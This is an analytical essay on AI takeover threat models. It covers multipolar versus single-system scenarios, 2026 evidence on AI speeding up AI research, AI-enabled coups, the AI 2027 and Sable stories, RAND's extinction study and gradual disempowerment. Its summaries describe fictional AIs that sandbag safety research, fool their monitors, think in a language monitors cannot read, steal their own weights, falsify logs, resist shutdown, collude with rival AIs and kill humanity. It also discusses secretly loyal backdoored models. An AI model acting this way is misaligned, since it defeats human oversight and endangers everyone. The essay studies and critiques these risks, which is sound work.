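A leader also has to beat all its rivals combined, which Napoleon eventually failed to do. Suppose one AI is three times as capable as each of five rivals. If capabilities add up, the five together are nearly 1.7 times as capable as the leader and can hold it back. Capabilities probably do add up for controlling territory or running factories, but they may not for outwitting an opponent, because five average chess players consulting each other still lose to a grandmaster. The rivals also have to form an alliance before it is too late, and they have no reason to do so if the leader hides its strength.

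Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, objects that people who worry about a Chinese lead rarely explain how a slightly better model would lead to military domination. Manufacturing, energy, minerals, logistics and alliances also matter. Nuclear weapons matter a great deal, since a country that is losing in every other way can still threaten to use them. Bauschard also asks those who think AI will make these factors irrelevant why the United States would still control an AI that powerful.

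All this makes one winner less likely, but people wouldn't necessarily be safe. Suppose two AIs have equal chances of winning a war that would destroy 40% of the world's resources. Each can expect half of the remaining 60%, or 30%. If they split everything peacefully, each would get 50%. They could also agree to build a successor that pursues both their goals, which would leave one agent again. People would get a share only if they could offer or threaten something. In *Colossus*, the American and Soviet computers reach a similar understanding with each other within days of meeting.

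Real AIs would find it harder, because each has to trust the other to keep the bargain. Inspecting each other's code, which writers on the subject often suppose AIs could do, would reveal little in current models, because the code is mostly billions of numbers that even the developers can't fully interpret. An AI could also do better by betraying the plot. If people reliably rewarded any system that reported another, every conspirator would have to worry about the rest. This protection depends on the AIs having different goals, and copies of one model might share the same goals and have nothing to bargain over.

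### Who is ahead now

The top-ranked AI model changes often in public rankings. On LMArena, a website where people vote between anonymous answers, the models that held first place during 2025 included xAI's Grok 3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November 2026, and that Google claimed the last of them ranked first on an index of coding agents.

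Freedom Bunker reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei thinks the leading American companies are usually within a few months of one another, and that Chinese models seldom trail them by more than six to 12 months. He runs one of those companies, but his figures fit ChinaTalk's. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in October 2025 that the best models anyone can download trailed the best models overall by about three months on average. With a four-month doubling, a three-month gap amounts to a factor of about 1.7.

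None of these leads looks decisive, and Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, assumes a world with "a sizable number of actors that can build powerful AI". But rankings and download pages cover only released models, so a company could be much further ahead in private. In *Superintelligence*, the crucial stage happens inside one project, where outsiders can't watch it.

Leaders don't always press their advantage, either. Tech Trenches quotes Amodei as writing that Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026 and probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". In November he announced that the company had delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, to January. If that put all of Anthropic's progress back by six weeks, the company would lose a factor of about 1.3 with a four-month doubling time and 8 with a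 two-week doubling time. The same delay would therefore sacrifice much more progress in an explosion than it does now. Tech Trenches is sceptical of the delay because nobody outside Anthropic can check when training would otherwise have begun.

### Has AI research begun to feed on itself?

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI models, spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 of its staff, and reported on 5 November. thezvi quotes the main conclusions in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI improving AI). METR concluded that Anthropic was making its models better at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

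METR relied partly on an index of test scores that included three unreleased models. Since October 2025, scores on this index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The researchers were confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the acceleration. Their best guess was that AI's help with research accounted for about 80% of it.

Anthropic staff who used the company's most capable internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. People often misjudge such gains, but 12 and 2 can both be right. If a project is half coding and half waiting for experiments, making the coding 12 times faster makes the whole project about 1.8 times faster.

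Analysts disagree about how much weight to put on METR's figure. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the tests are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. The philosopher Toby Ord also arrives at 1.4, but by a different method. According to Rodriguez's summary of Ord's argument in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Mythos came from a much bigger training run, which would normally bring a one-off jump, and without that jump the trend line is less steep.

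Defenders of the estimate reply that the test scores weren't METR's main evidence. But Anthropic removed most of the main evidence before publication, as the researchers say at the top of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the removals in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that publishing what drives the speed-up would give others a roadmap for going faster. If he is right, secrecy is protecting Anthropic's lead, and readers have to take METR's judgement partly on trust.

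Some acceleration looks likely, and AI is probably responsible for a good part of it, but this is still well short of Good's machine. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR found that AI still couldn't make major advances in the core of model training on its own, though staff described signs that this could happen soon. METR also found no clear shortage of ideas, chips or data that would stop further acceleration in the next 12 months, but it isn't confident about this because its view of these shortages changed several times during the study.

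Part of the public argument about recursive self-improvement is over what the term means. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote in September that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer. He attributed much of this to recursive self-improvement, by which he meant AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI. In November he discussed *full* recursive self-improvement, in which a model builds its successor with no human involvement, and said that today's AI can't do it. Someone using the first meaning will say that recursive self-improvement has started and someone using the second will say that it hasn't, though they may agree about everything happening in the laboratory.

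Anthropic's own warning threshold lies between the two, at the point where AI's help doubles the pace of progress. In August the company said that progress had sped up by less than a factor of 2. Rodriguez reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's private numbers. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. On 10 November Anthropic told investors that it had now met the threshold. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) points out that the company based this on the models it expects to build and its overall rate of progress, while a separate document said that its newest released model hadn't met the threshold.

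If the pace of progress doubles, the doubling time halves and the advantage from any given lead is squared. A two-month lead that gave an advantage of 1.4 times would then give one of 2 times. Shortening the doubling time from four months to two weeks would take three such speed-ups in a row, and METR has evidence for at most one.

The evidence is also more relevant to whether an explosion will happen than to whether a single system would win. METR studied one company, Anthropic, and its figure is smaller when other companies' models are included, which could mean that Anthropic was partly catching up. Google's Logan Kilpatrick said in September that his company was also seeing "early signs of recursive self-improvement". If several companies speed up together, each month of lead becomes more valuable, but another company can still take the lead until one speeds up so much that the others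 can never catch up.

Amodei wants Congress to make companies wait 60 to 90 days before they use a new frontier model to help build the next one. The rule, which he compares to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, would keep doubling times from becoming drastically shorter. If every developer obeyed it, small leads would stay small. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objected that the plan covers aligning AI at length but doesn't address how to align the officials who would be in control.

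### A few people instead of a machine

Le Pogam's worry about governments is an old one, but AI could make it worse. A singleton can be human. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine how one might arise if a small group, or even one person, used AI to seize power.

They start from the premise that people who seize power have always needed other people. Soldiers have to follow orders and officials have to keep working, and any of them can refuse, as most of the Soviet command centres did when they received a mistaken order in the 1970s. If AI can do the work of soldiers and officials, a leader no longer has to persuade them.

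Davidson and his co-authors identify three dangers. Leaders could replace staff with AI systems that are openly loyal to them instead of to the law. Somebody inside an AI company could also give its models a secret loyalty, which might survive the usual tests and spread to every government office and army that bought the models. If AI systems were doing AI research by then, they could pass the loyalty on to their successors. Finally, a few people at the leading company might have exclusive access, perhaps for only a few months, to AI they could use for weapons design, hacking and political strategy that nobody else could match.

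That last case is the lead-time argument with people in place of the machine, and many of the same objections apply. A group with a 1.4-fold advantage over its rivals isn't going to conquer anyone. But a group inside a government already commands an army and a police force, so it could take over its own country without outgrowing the world, perhaps with only a small lead. Dominating other countries would take a far larger one.

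This threat needs fewer assumptions than Bostrom's. The AI has to be capable and do as it is told, but it doesn't have to develop its own goals or hide them from its developers. The motive is also familiar, since people have been staging coups for thousands of years. But human conspirators quarrel, grow old and get caught, and they might lose control of the AI they rely on.

"AI-Enabled Coups" recommends that AI companies and governments forbid the use of AI for coups, train models to refuse to help with them, and let outside experts check models for secret loyalties. It also recommends giving several groups access to the most powerful systems, so that nobody has exclusive access. That last measure is in tension with preventing an AI takeover. Putting all advanced AI into one closely guarded national project could reduce theft and end the race between companies, but it would also give the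 project's leaders the exclusive access that makes a coup easier.

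## Two detailed takeover stories from 2025

Two accounts from 2025 include the dates, companies and factories that Bostrom's takeover story leaves out. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), published in April, is a forecast written as a month-by-month story. Daniel Kokotajlo used to work at OpenAI, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the text to make it more readable. In September Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book whose middle chapters follow an AI called Sable. Humanity dies in both stories, but neither AI attacks as early as Skynet does.

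### AI 2027

The authors wrote two endings, and people stay in control in one of them. The other, the "race" ending, goes like this:

1. OpenBrain, a fictional American company, uses AI to build better AI. By March 2027 it runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, which do the work of 50,000 copies of the best human programmer, each working 30 times faster. This only quadruples the pace of its research into better algorithms, partly because experiments still need chips. By September, 300,000 copies of Agent-4 make a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week. This step takes huge data centres, and everyone at the company wants it to happen.
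2. Agent-4 has the wrong goals, because its training rewarded success far more than honesty. It secretly does bad work on research that might expose it. That requires fooling the weaker AIs that monitor it, and it doesn't quite manage this. When researchers add random noise to Agent-4, it gets better at some safety tasks, as if it had been using its abilities to fail.
3. People keep using it anyway. A whistleblower leaks the evidence, but a Chinese company is only two months behind, so a committee of managers and officials votes 6–4 to continue. The AI needs human cooperation here more than any special ability.
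4. Agent-4 designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4. To do this it has to solve the problem that defeated its makers, which is how to give an AI the goals you want. It also needs access, which it has because OpenBrain put it in charge of both the design work and the company's cybersecurity.
5. Agent-5 becomes a trusted adviser to the US government and persuades the military that China is building terrifying weapons. A Chinese AI makes the same case in Beijing. Both governments set up special economic zones where AI plans production, investors supply trillions of dollars, and well-paid workers build the factories. By the end of 2028 the zones are making a million robots a month.
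6. The American and Chinese AIs negotiate a peace treaty, under which a new AI that they design together, Consensus-1, replaces them both. It waits until its robots can do everything it needs. In mid-2030 it kills nearly everyone with biological weapons, and drones find most of the survivors.

The authors think the story would still work if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist, and they avoid giving it a magical power to persuade. People give it most of its power because its advice is excellent and they are afraid of China. The authors think December 2027 is probably the last month in which humans have any plausible chance of keeping control. The killing comes about two and a half years later, so the takeover is sudden only if one counts from the attack.

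### Sable

A fictional company called Galvanic tests Sable overnight on hard maths problems, using 200,000 chips for 16 hours. Within an hour Sable is thinking in a new internal language that the company's monitors can't reliably check. The rest of the plot, as told in SuperSummary's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a study guide to the book, needs the following:

| What happens | What Sable has to be able to do | What it needs from people and equipment |
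|---|---|---|
| Sable plants habits of thought that its next round of training will strengthen | Predict how training will change it | Galvanic trains it on the night's work, then sells it |
| Copies inside customers' companies start to coordinate, and Sable steals its own weights | Break into computers or smuggle out a large file | Network access, and 2,000 chips that it steals or diverts |
| It replaces a smaller model, Sable-mini, with its own design | Get into Galvanic's systems and falsify the logs | Galvanic releases Sable-mini to the public |
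| It collects money and helpers, and sabotages rival AI companies | Commit fraud, persuade people, and do ordinary freelance work | People it pays or deceives, and some robots in a barn |
| A pandemic makes people dependent on treatments that Sable-mini designs | Advanced biology | A researcher who acts on an AI's suggestion, and the world's AI chips, which people hand over |
| Robots replace the dead, and Sable learns to improve itself | Understand its own workings completely | Robot factories |

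Six months after the outbreak, a tenth of humanity is dead, and the shortage of workers ends all resistance to automation. Sable can't let everyone die yet, because people still run the power stations and data centres, so it uses its control of the treatments to choose whom to save. Three years after leaving the laboratory, it becomes superintelligent and builds molecular machines whose waste heat eventually boils the oceans.

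For those three years Sable is clever but limited. Like Galvanic, it has the problem that training can change an AI's goals, so it can't safely retrain itself. Yudkowsky and Soares explain in *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, on the book's website, If Anyone Builds It, that they wanted an especially slow and comprehensible story. The story could instead have gone straight from the overnight test to superintelligence, with Galvanic telling Sable to improve itself as much as possible.

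The slow version matters for defence. *If the story started later, would the world be better prepared?*, also on the website, argues that tighter security at DNA laboratories and on the internet would barely help, because a superintelligence would find another way to act. That may be true of Sable in the final chapter. But in its first year, Sable steals computing time and fakes video interviews for freelance jobs, and a bank's fraud department might catch it then.

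### Where one system acts and where several combine

Each AI consists of many copies. In *AI 2027*, a single copy of Agent-4 doesn't mind being switched off, because that is a routine part of its work, but the copies as a group try to preserve themselves and gain influence. Agent-5's 400,000 copies share a memory. Sable has one central copy that coordinates the others, which follow its plan because of habits of thought it planted in training. Each AI counts as one agent if the test is a shared goal or a reliable chain of command.

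The Sable story assumes a lot about the copies' loyalty to Sable. They spend months working for different companies on different tasks, and the plan fails if a few of them come to prefer their customers' goals. A single copy could also ruin the plan by reporting it with evidence, but no copy does so in either story.

The AIs in the two stories deal with rivals differently. Sable sabotages other AI companies, although some military laboratories are beyond its reach. Agent-5 makes a deal with its rival, much as Colossus did with Guardian. Their treaty discourages cheating by having each country gradually replace the AI on its chips with Consensus-1. A side that cheats when the swap is 30% complete has to fight its whole opponent and the 30% of its own machines that already follow the treaty. Consensus-1 has replaced both systems before anyone dies.

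*Why did you tell a story with only one AI* explains why no other AI in the story is as clever as Sable. Yudkowsky and Soares's best guess is that some threshold separates today's AIs from ones that can develop their own technology, which extends the point about chimpanzees that Yudkowsky made against Hanson. They compare it to a nuclear chain reaction, which dies out if each neutron produces 0.98 more but explodes if each produces 1.02. A small lead across such a threshold would be enough to win. But they add that it doesn't really matter whether one AI or a group pushes humanity aside. That is fair when the question is whether people survive, though it means their argument would hold even if the single-system scenario were false.

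The AI Futures Project, the team behind *AI 2027*, has also moved away from a single leader. Its newer scenario, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), starts from the observation that several companies were competing for first place at the beginning of 2026. In it, OpenBrain has two strong competitors, each only a month behind.

### Machines that no longer need people

Both AIs wait for robots before they let humanity die, so they do better than Skynet on Ajeya Cotra's test of whether machines could carry on after a plague killed everyone. Today's AI would fail that test quickly, and for now its growth is making it depend on more people. America's energy sector employed about 8.5 million people in 2024, and Fortune's *America's energy sector needs 500,000 more workers by 2030 thanks to AI* (2026) quotes a report that describes skilled labour as a growing constraint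 on building data centres. CSIS's *GenAI's Human Infrastructure Challenge* also points to a need for electricians and cooling technicians.

Computers also break. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours, and traced most to hardware. Software handled nearly all the restarts, but it can't replace a burnt-out chip or a leaking pipe. An AI without human help would need robots to do that, other robots to repair those, and a source of new chips.

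*The industrial explosion*, a rough research note by Davidson and Hadshar for the research organisation Forethought, divides AI's expansion of industry into three stages. At first AI directs human workers, then robots replace them, and finally tiny machines build things almost atom by atom. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that in the first stage AI could double what each worker produces, triple output again by running organisations better, and double the number of manual workers. Together these would multiply output by 12, which they round to about 10. They think this could happen within a few years, and people would then be at their most productive just before robots made them redundant.

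In the second stage, Davidson and Hadshar think robots and their factories could make a complete copy of themselves about once a year. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* reaches a similar figure for a fully automated economy, using US government tables of what each industry buys from every other (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do any mental work a person can). The interview in Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth?* also covers an estimate from such tables, of about a year even with heavy regulation. These two estimates aren't really independent evidence, because they use the same kind of table. By comparison, the human economy takes about 20 years to double.

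Maintenance greatly affects these numbers. Suppose a robot economy owns 100 machines and builds 80 more in a year. If 10 wear out, it grows by 70% and doubles in about 16 months. If 40 wear out, it grows by 40% and takes about two years to double. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill discuss the case for doubling every week, which would need machines that reproduce more like insects than like car factories.

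Chip production and mining could be slower to expand than robot production. A leading chip plant takes years to build and depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes, each with more than 100,000 parts. The International Energy Agency has estimated that a new mine takes over 16 years on average from discovery to first production. Permits and financing account for part of that, and a government could waive the permits in a special economic zone. Forethought's interview doesn't treat scarce raw materials as a hard barrier, but even if there is enough copper in the ground, mining it could take too long for an AI that needs it within months. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* says almost nobody is working out how long a superintelligence would need to develop particular technologies, or what resources it would use. All the growth estimates are therefore rough.

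If the zones in *AI 2027* make a million robots a month at the end of 2028 and the rate doubles every year, they will have made about 32 million more by mid-2030. *AI 2027* describes growth speeding up roughly thirtyfold, which would mean a doubling time of about eight months and about 43 million robots. Either number could replace a lot of electricians, especially as robots can work at night. But the robot economy has also filled large parts of the ocean by early 2030, which would be hard for 43 million robots to do. To get that far, growth would have to be much faster than the scenario's figures suggest, or the attack would have to come some years later.

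### RAND's test

RAND, an American research institute best known for its work on nuclear strategy, examined the last step separately. For *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon started from the hypothesis that no one could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to find one. They considered nuclear war, engineered diseases and deliberate changes to the climate, and reasoned through each using evidence about its physical effects. This method didn't produce a probability.

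People are hard to wipe out because there are so many of them in so many places. RAND judged that even an AI that launched every nuclear weapon on Earth would probably leave survivors. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave about 800,000, so an AI would have to hunt them down. ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist* reports that pandemics were a bigger threat than nuclear war and climate change, which were unlikely to cause extinction. But RAND didn't rule out extinction.

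According to the study, an AI would need four things to succeed: the goal of causing extinction, control of the physical systems that would do the killing, the ability to persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and the ability to survive without people. The Sociable, a technology news site, stresses the second, reporting that AI could do great damage if people gave it access to critical systems and the power to make decisions.

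Both stories meet most of the conditions on the list. Agent-5 gets its access and its robots from governments, while Sable gets them through theft, trade and disaster. But the first condition looks too strict, because Sable could finish off humanity without wanting to, by boiling the oceans to cool its reactors.

Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* objects that the study makes extinction look harder to cause than it is. An AI that had already taken control could make people do much of the work, and it could take as long as it wanted. This is a good reply if the takeover comes first, as it does in *AI 2027*. It also shows that RAND's question about extinction has little to do with takeover. An AI could run the world for a century with eight billion people still alive, and RAND's test would apply only if it then decided to kill them.

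### Capability is not power

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, published *AI as Normal Technology* in the same month as *AI 2027*. They argue that capability doesn't automatically bring power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. Human brains have changed little in tens of thousands of years, but tools and institutions have enormously increased human power. An AI would also need tools, and people can decide which ones it gets.

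Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to adopt AI slowly. Somebody has to turn a new AI method into a product, then people have to learn to use it, and then organisations have to rearrange their work around it. Factories took about 40 years to get large gains from electricity, because owners first had to redesign their buildings and production lines. Adoption is even slower where mistakes are dangerous, for good reasons. When outside researchers checked one widely used program for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, they found that it missed two-thirds of cases. Narayanan and Kapoor expect companies to test AI on less important decisions before trusting it with critical ones, and to limit its permissions even then.

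This is a strong objection to the middle of both stories. It's hard to imagine the US government building special economic zones, waiving the rules and letting an AI manage them, all within about a year. Mobilisation in the Second World War, which *AI 2027* uses as a comparison, was that fast in places, but the country was at war.

The objection is weaker in two other places. First, trial runs on less important work can't rule out Bostrom's treacherous turn, and Agent-5 passes the kind of trial that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. Second, an AI company can use its own new model on the day training finishes, without approval from a hospital or regulator. In Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Scott Alexander distinguishes limits on AI progress, such as computing power, from limits on automation, such as the time it takes to build factories. The scenario avoids the limits on automation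 at first because research speeds up inside data centres, and a superintelligence has to deal with factories only after that.

The two groups agree on more than the titles of their work suggest. In a joint article in Asterisk in November 2025, both accepted that AI will behave like a normal technology until it can do nearly everything people can, and that such an AI wouldn't be a normal technology if it arrived soon. They still disagree about whether it will arrive soon.

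### The odds of a long story

A story can't be more likely than its least likely step. Suppose each of the six steps in the race ending has an 80% chance of happening once the earlier ones have happened. The chance of all six is then 0.8⁶, or about 26%. At 60% per step, it is under 5%. Every extra detail, such as a 6–4 vote or a date in mid-2030, lowers the chance further.

Readers tend to find a story more likely when it has more detail. In an experiment that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported in 1983, some professional forecasters estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations. Others estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would then break off. The second group's estimates were about three times as high, although an invasion was only one of the ways a break could come about. A detailed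 takeover story could mislead people in the same way.

Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge this in *Why did you pick this setup?*, on the book's website, where they write that every detail is an opportunity to be wrong and describe their story as "more plausible, and thus less realistic". Their main claim is that the ending is predictable even though the details aren't, just as a grandmaster playing a modern chess program can predict who will win but not the program's moves. They also suggest other beginnings. In one, AI progress stalls for a decade before someone finds a better algorithm. In another, progress is steady, with no breakthrough, until one ordinary day the AIs could win if they coordinated.

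The arithmetic can support them. If there were 20 independent ways for AI to take over and each had a 5% chance of working, the chance of at least one working would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Dividing an event into steps can also make it look far too unlikely. In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver listed six hurdles between Donald Trump and the Republican nomination. He gave Trump a 50% chance at each, or about 2% overall, but Trump won the nomination. Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. People forget that a candidate who clears the first three hurdles is probably stronger than they thought, so his chances at the next three should rise.

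But routes to takeover aren't independent, because they all require an AI with goals that conflict with what people want and the ability to act on those goals before anyone stops it. If there is only a 20% chance of such an AI, no number of routes can push the total above 20%. Multiplying that 20% by the 64% from before gives about 13%. Most of the disagreement about these two stories is about how likely such an AI is. Yudkowsky and Soares think it is close to certain if companies keep racing to build superintelligence, and they base their case on the arguments in the first part of the book rather than on Sable.

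### How *AI 2027* has done so far

The authors have corrected their dates in public. In July 2025 they noted in *AI 2027* that updates to their model had pushed back its median date for a superhuman programmer by a year and a half. In November they explained that 2027 had been their single most likely year for AGI, while their median dates were somewhat later. In December they replaced a graph they had drawn incorrectly.

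In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the scenario's predictions for 2025. They found that progress on the measurable predictions was about 65% as fast as predicted, while most of the predictions without numbers were on schedule. If progress continued at that pace, the superhuman programmer predicted for March 2027 would arrive around March 2028. In April 2026 they moved their own estimates earlier again, after a series of strong results.

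*AI 2027* may not be far off on one important measure, how much AI speeds up AI research. In the story, AI makes OpenBrain's algorithmic research 50% faster in early 2026 and twice as fast by about the end of the year. METR's estimate for Anthropic in October 2026 was also about twice as fast, but it measured how quickly models were improving overall, including from extra computing power, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.

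None of this tests the takeover part of the forecast, since Agent-4 doesn't appear until September 2027. The authors consider their forecast up to the end of 2026 much better grounded than the rest, because they could mostly extend existing trends.

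## Gradual disempowerment, or losing control without a takeover

Agent-4 and Sable both have to deceive the people who built them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose control without any deception. Companies, governments and individuals each hand work to AI because it does the work better or more cheaply. After enough handovers, people still vote and own shares but have very little influence over what happens.

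*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) defines humanity's control as its collective ability to set and reset the goals that determine its future. Nobody has ever been in charge of humanity, but it could still lose control in this sense. Countries used this ability when they banned leaded petrol. Enough people came to want a change, and the oil companies had to comply.

### Why institutions serve people

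Economies, cultures and governments give people a fair amount of what they want, partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting, striking or buying another brand. Kulveit and colleagues think a second reason matters more, which is that these systems can't run without people. Even a dictator who despises the population needs soldiers, clerks and taxpayers, so he can't let them all starve. This is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a country that didn't need its people. The argument goes roughly like this:

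1. Institutions serve people partly because they depend on people's work, taxes, votes and consent.
2. AI becomes a better or cheaper substitute for people in nearly all kinds of work, including making decisions.
3. Competition pushes each company and government to switch, and those that refuse fall behind.
4. Institutions then have less reason to give people what they want, and people have less leverage to insist.
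5. As one institution drifts, it weakens people's hold on the others.
6. In the end people can't command resources or influence outcomes, and they can't reverse the change.

American consumers account for about 70% of spending, and about 60% of national income goes to labour. A café opens because its customers have money, which comes mostly from their work. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks, and people moved on to others. People using calculators still had to know what to calculate, but AI may do that part too. A company can also copy a trained model in minutes, while a new accountant takes years to train and the company owes payroll taxes for employing one.

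The switch to AI can reinforce itself before AI is good enough to replace people. A student who expects machines to do all translation won't spend five years learning Finnish, so in five years there are fewer translators and more reason to use the machine. Wages may also rise for a long time and then collapse, as they do in a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues include. People who do the remaining tasks become more valuable as AI takes over the others, until it does those tasks too. Rising wages therefore wouldn't show that the argument was wrong.

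Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In the milder one, people keep getting richer while their share of the economy shrinks towards zero. In the severe one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, so a family can't afford to heat its home even though it has endless free entertainment.

The cultural part of the argument treats ideas as things that compete to spread. Until now they have needed human hosts, so an ideology that killed all its followers would die with them. An idea that AI systems could pass to one another wouldn't need human hosts. The paper's example is Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Journalists wrote about it, their articles went into the training data of later models, and a few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behaviour in another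 company's model. This is the vaguest part of the paper, and Sydney, which did little harm, is weak evidence for a claim about the whole of human culture.

Governments depend on people for revenue and obedience. South Korea and Taiwan were autocracies that educated their populations because they needed skilled workers, and within about two generations both were democracies. A government that could run its police, army and tax office on AI would have less need to educate anyone, and its AI police wouldn't refuse to fire on a crowd. Davidson and his co-authors also worry about losing people who can refuse orders, in their case because of coups. But this could happen without anyone planning a coup, if successive ministers replaced staff with AI to cut costs.

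Kulveit and colleagues argue that the economy can influence the state and voters, even though people normally expect the state to correct the economy and voters to correct the state. Tobacco companies used their profits for decades to shape both laws and public attitudes, and AI companies will have much larger profits to protect. Even a successful correction can move the problem somewhere else. If AI takes most jobs, voters could demand a basic income, which would prevent poverty but leave people dependent on a government that no longer depended on them.

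### A worked example

Suppose an economy earns 100 a year, 60 in wages and 40 in profits, rents and interest, and the government taxes all income at 30%. Then suppose AI takes over most work and wages fall to 10, while total income stays at 100.

| | Wages are 60 | Wages are 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Tax from wages | 18 | 3 |
| Tax from other income | 12 | 27 |
| Total tax | 30 | 30 |
| Tax lost if workers earning half of all wages stop work | at least 9 | at least 1.5 |

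In the first case, a big strike costs the government nearly a third of its revenue, not counting the profits lost in idle factories. In the second, it costs a twentieth and the factories may keep running, so the strike puts less financial pressure on the government.

But the government still collects 30, so it can afford the same schools and hospitals. The people who receive the other 90 may include millions of pensioners with savings, who can vote. Workers don't have to be poor, either. If the economy grew tenfold and wages stayed at a tenth of income, workers would together earn 100, as much as the whole economy did before, while supplying a tenth of the tax. One source of their leverage would shrink, but that doesn't mean a government would take advantage of it.

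The best real-world evidence comes from rentier states, which live on oil or similar income instead of taxing their citizens. Kulveit and colleagues point out that such governments can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite, and that citizens who pay no tax tend to take less part in politics. Norway has remained a democracy despite enormous oil revenue, but it had strong democratic institutions before it found oil. If AI has similar effects, the strength of a country's institutions when the money starts to come in will matter a great deal.

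*Gradual Disempowerment* could use more cases like this. A commenter on the paper's LessWrong post asked for more concrete scenarios and empirical claims, and mentioned rentier states as one of the few examples it has.

### Christiano's whimper and Kasirzadeh's storm

The idea predates the term "gradual disempowerment". In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI researcher Paul Christiano rejected the picture of a malicious machine that takes its creators by surprise. He offered a two-part story instead, and called the first part "going out with a whimper".

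Christiano distinguishes goals that are easy to measure from goals that aren't. If a campaign wants Bob to vote for Alice, it can try many messages and keep the ones that work. If it wants to help Bob work out whether he *should* vote for Alice, trial and error won't work, because nobody can quickly measure the result. Even when a goal seems measurable, the measure can be misleading. A police force can cut reported crime by preventing crimes or by discouraging reports. Christiano expects machine learning to make people much better at hitting measurable targets, which would widen the gap between how well they can pursue the two kinds of goals.

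For a while, people notice when the measures are misleading and fix them. The police chief starts to count hospital admissions as well as complaints. Eventually the system becomes too complicated for people to repair without AI, and the AI doing the repairs is also optimizing for a measure. There may be no moment when everyone agrees that something has gone wrong, particularly because people really are getting richer. Countries that slow down to consider the problem fall behind the others.

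Kulveit and colleagues think people could lose influence even if every AI did exactly what its owner asked, unlike in Christiano's scenario, where AIs pursue slightly wrong targets. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* calls this a "Phase 2" problem, meaning something that can still go wrong after Phase 1, which is getting AI to do what people intend and preventing catastrophic misuse. It also warns that "gradual" might mean only a few years.

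Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes a "decisive" catastrophe, in which a superintelligence causes a single abrupt event, from an "accumulative" one. On the accumulative hypothesis, smaller AI-related harms build up and interact, making society less able to absorb shocks, until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse. Climate change is somewhat similar, since it results from the accumulation of carbon dioxide emissions that hardly matter tonne by tonne.

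Kasirzadeh illustrates the hypothesis with a story set in 2040. Fake videos have ruined public debate, criminals break into homes through smart refrigerators, and networks of hijacked devices attack power grids. Governments watch everybody. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and few new ones have replaced them. A country could cope with any one of these problems, but a power cut is much more dangerous when nobody believes official announcements and a third of people are out of work.

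Kulveit and colleagues cite Kasirzadeh as a related account, but the two would produce different warning signs. In Kasirzadeh's 2040 story, things visibly break. In the scenario Kulveit and colleagues describe, governments and companies may work better than ever, with less crime, less petty corruption and faster growth, while giving less and less attention to people. A statistician who tracked outages, fraud and unemployment to detect Kasirzadeh's scenario might see nothing alarming in Kulveit's.

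### The six claims compared

| Claim | Single-system scenario | Kulveit and colleagues | Kasirzadeh |
|---|---|---|---|
| There is one system | Yes | No. Many AIs, companies and states | No. Many AIs and many human users |
| It is self-aware | Yes in the films; it needs at least situational awareness | Not necessary | Not necessary |
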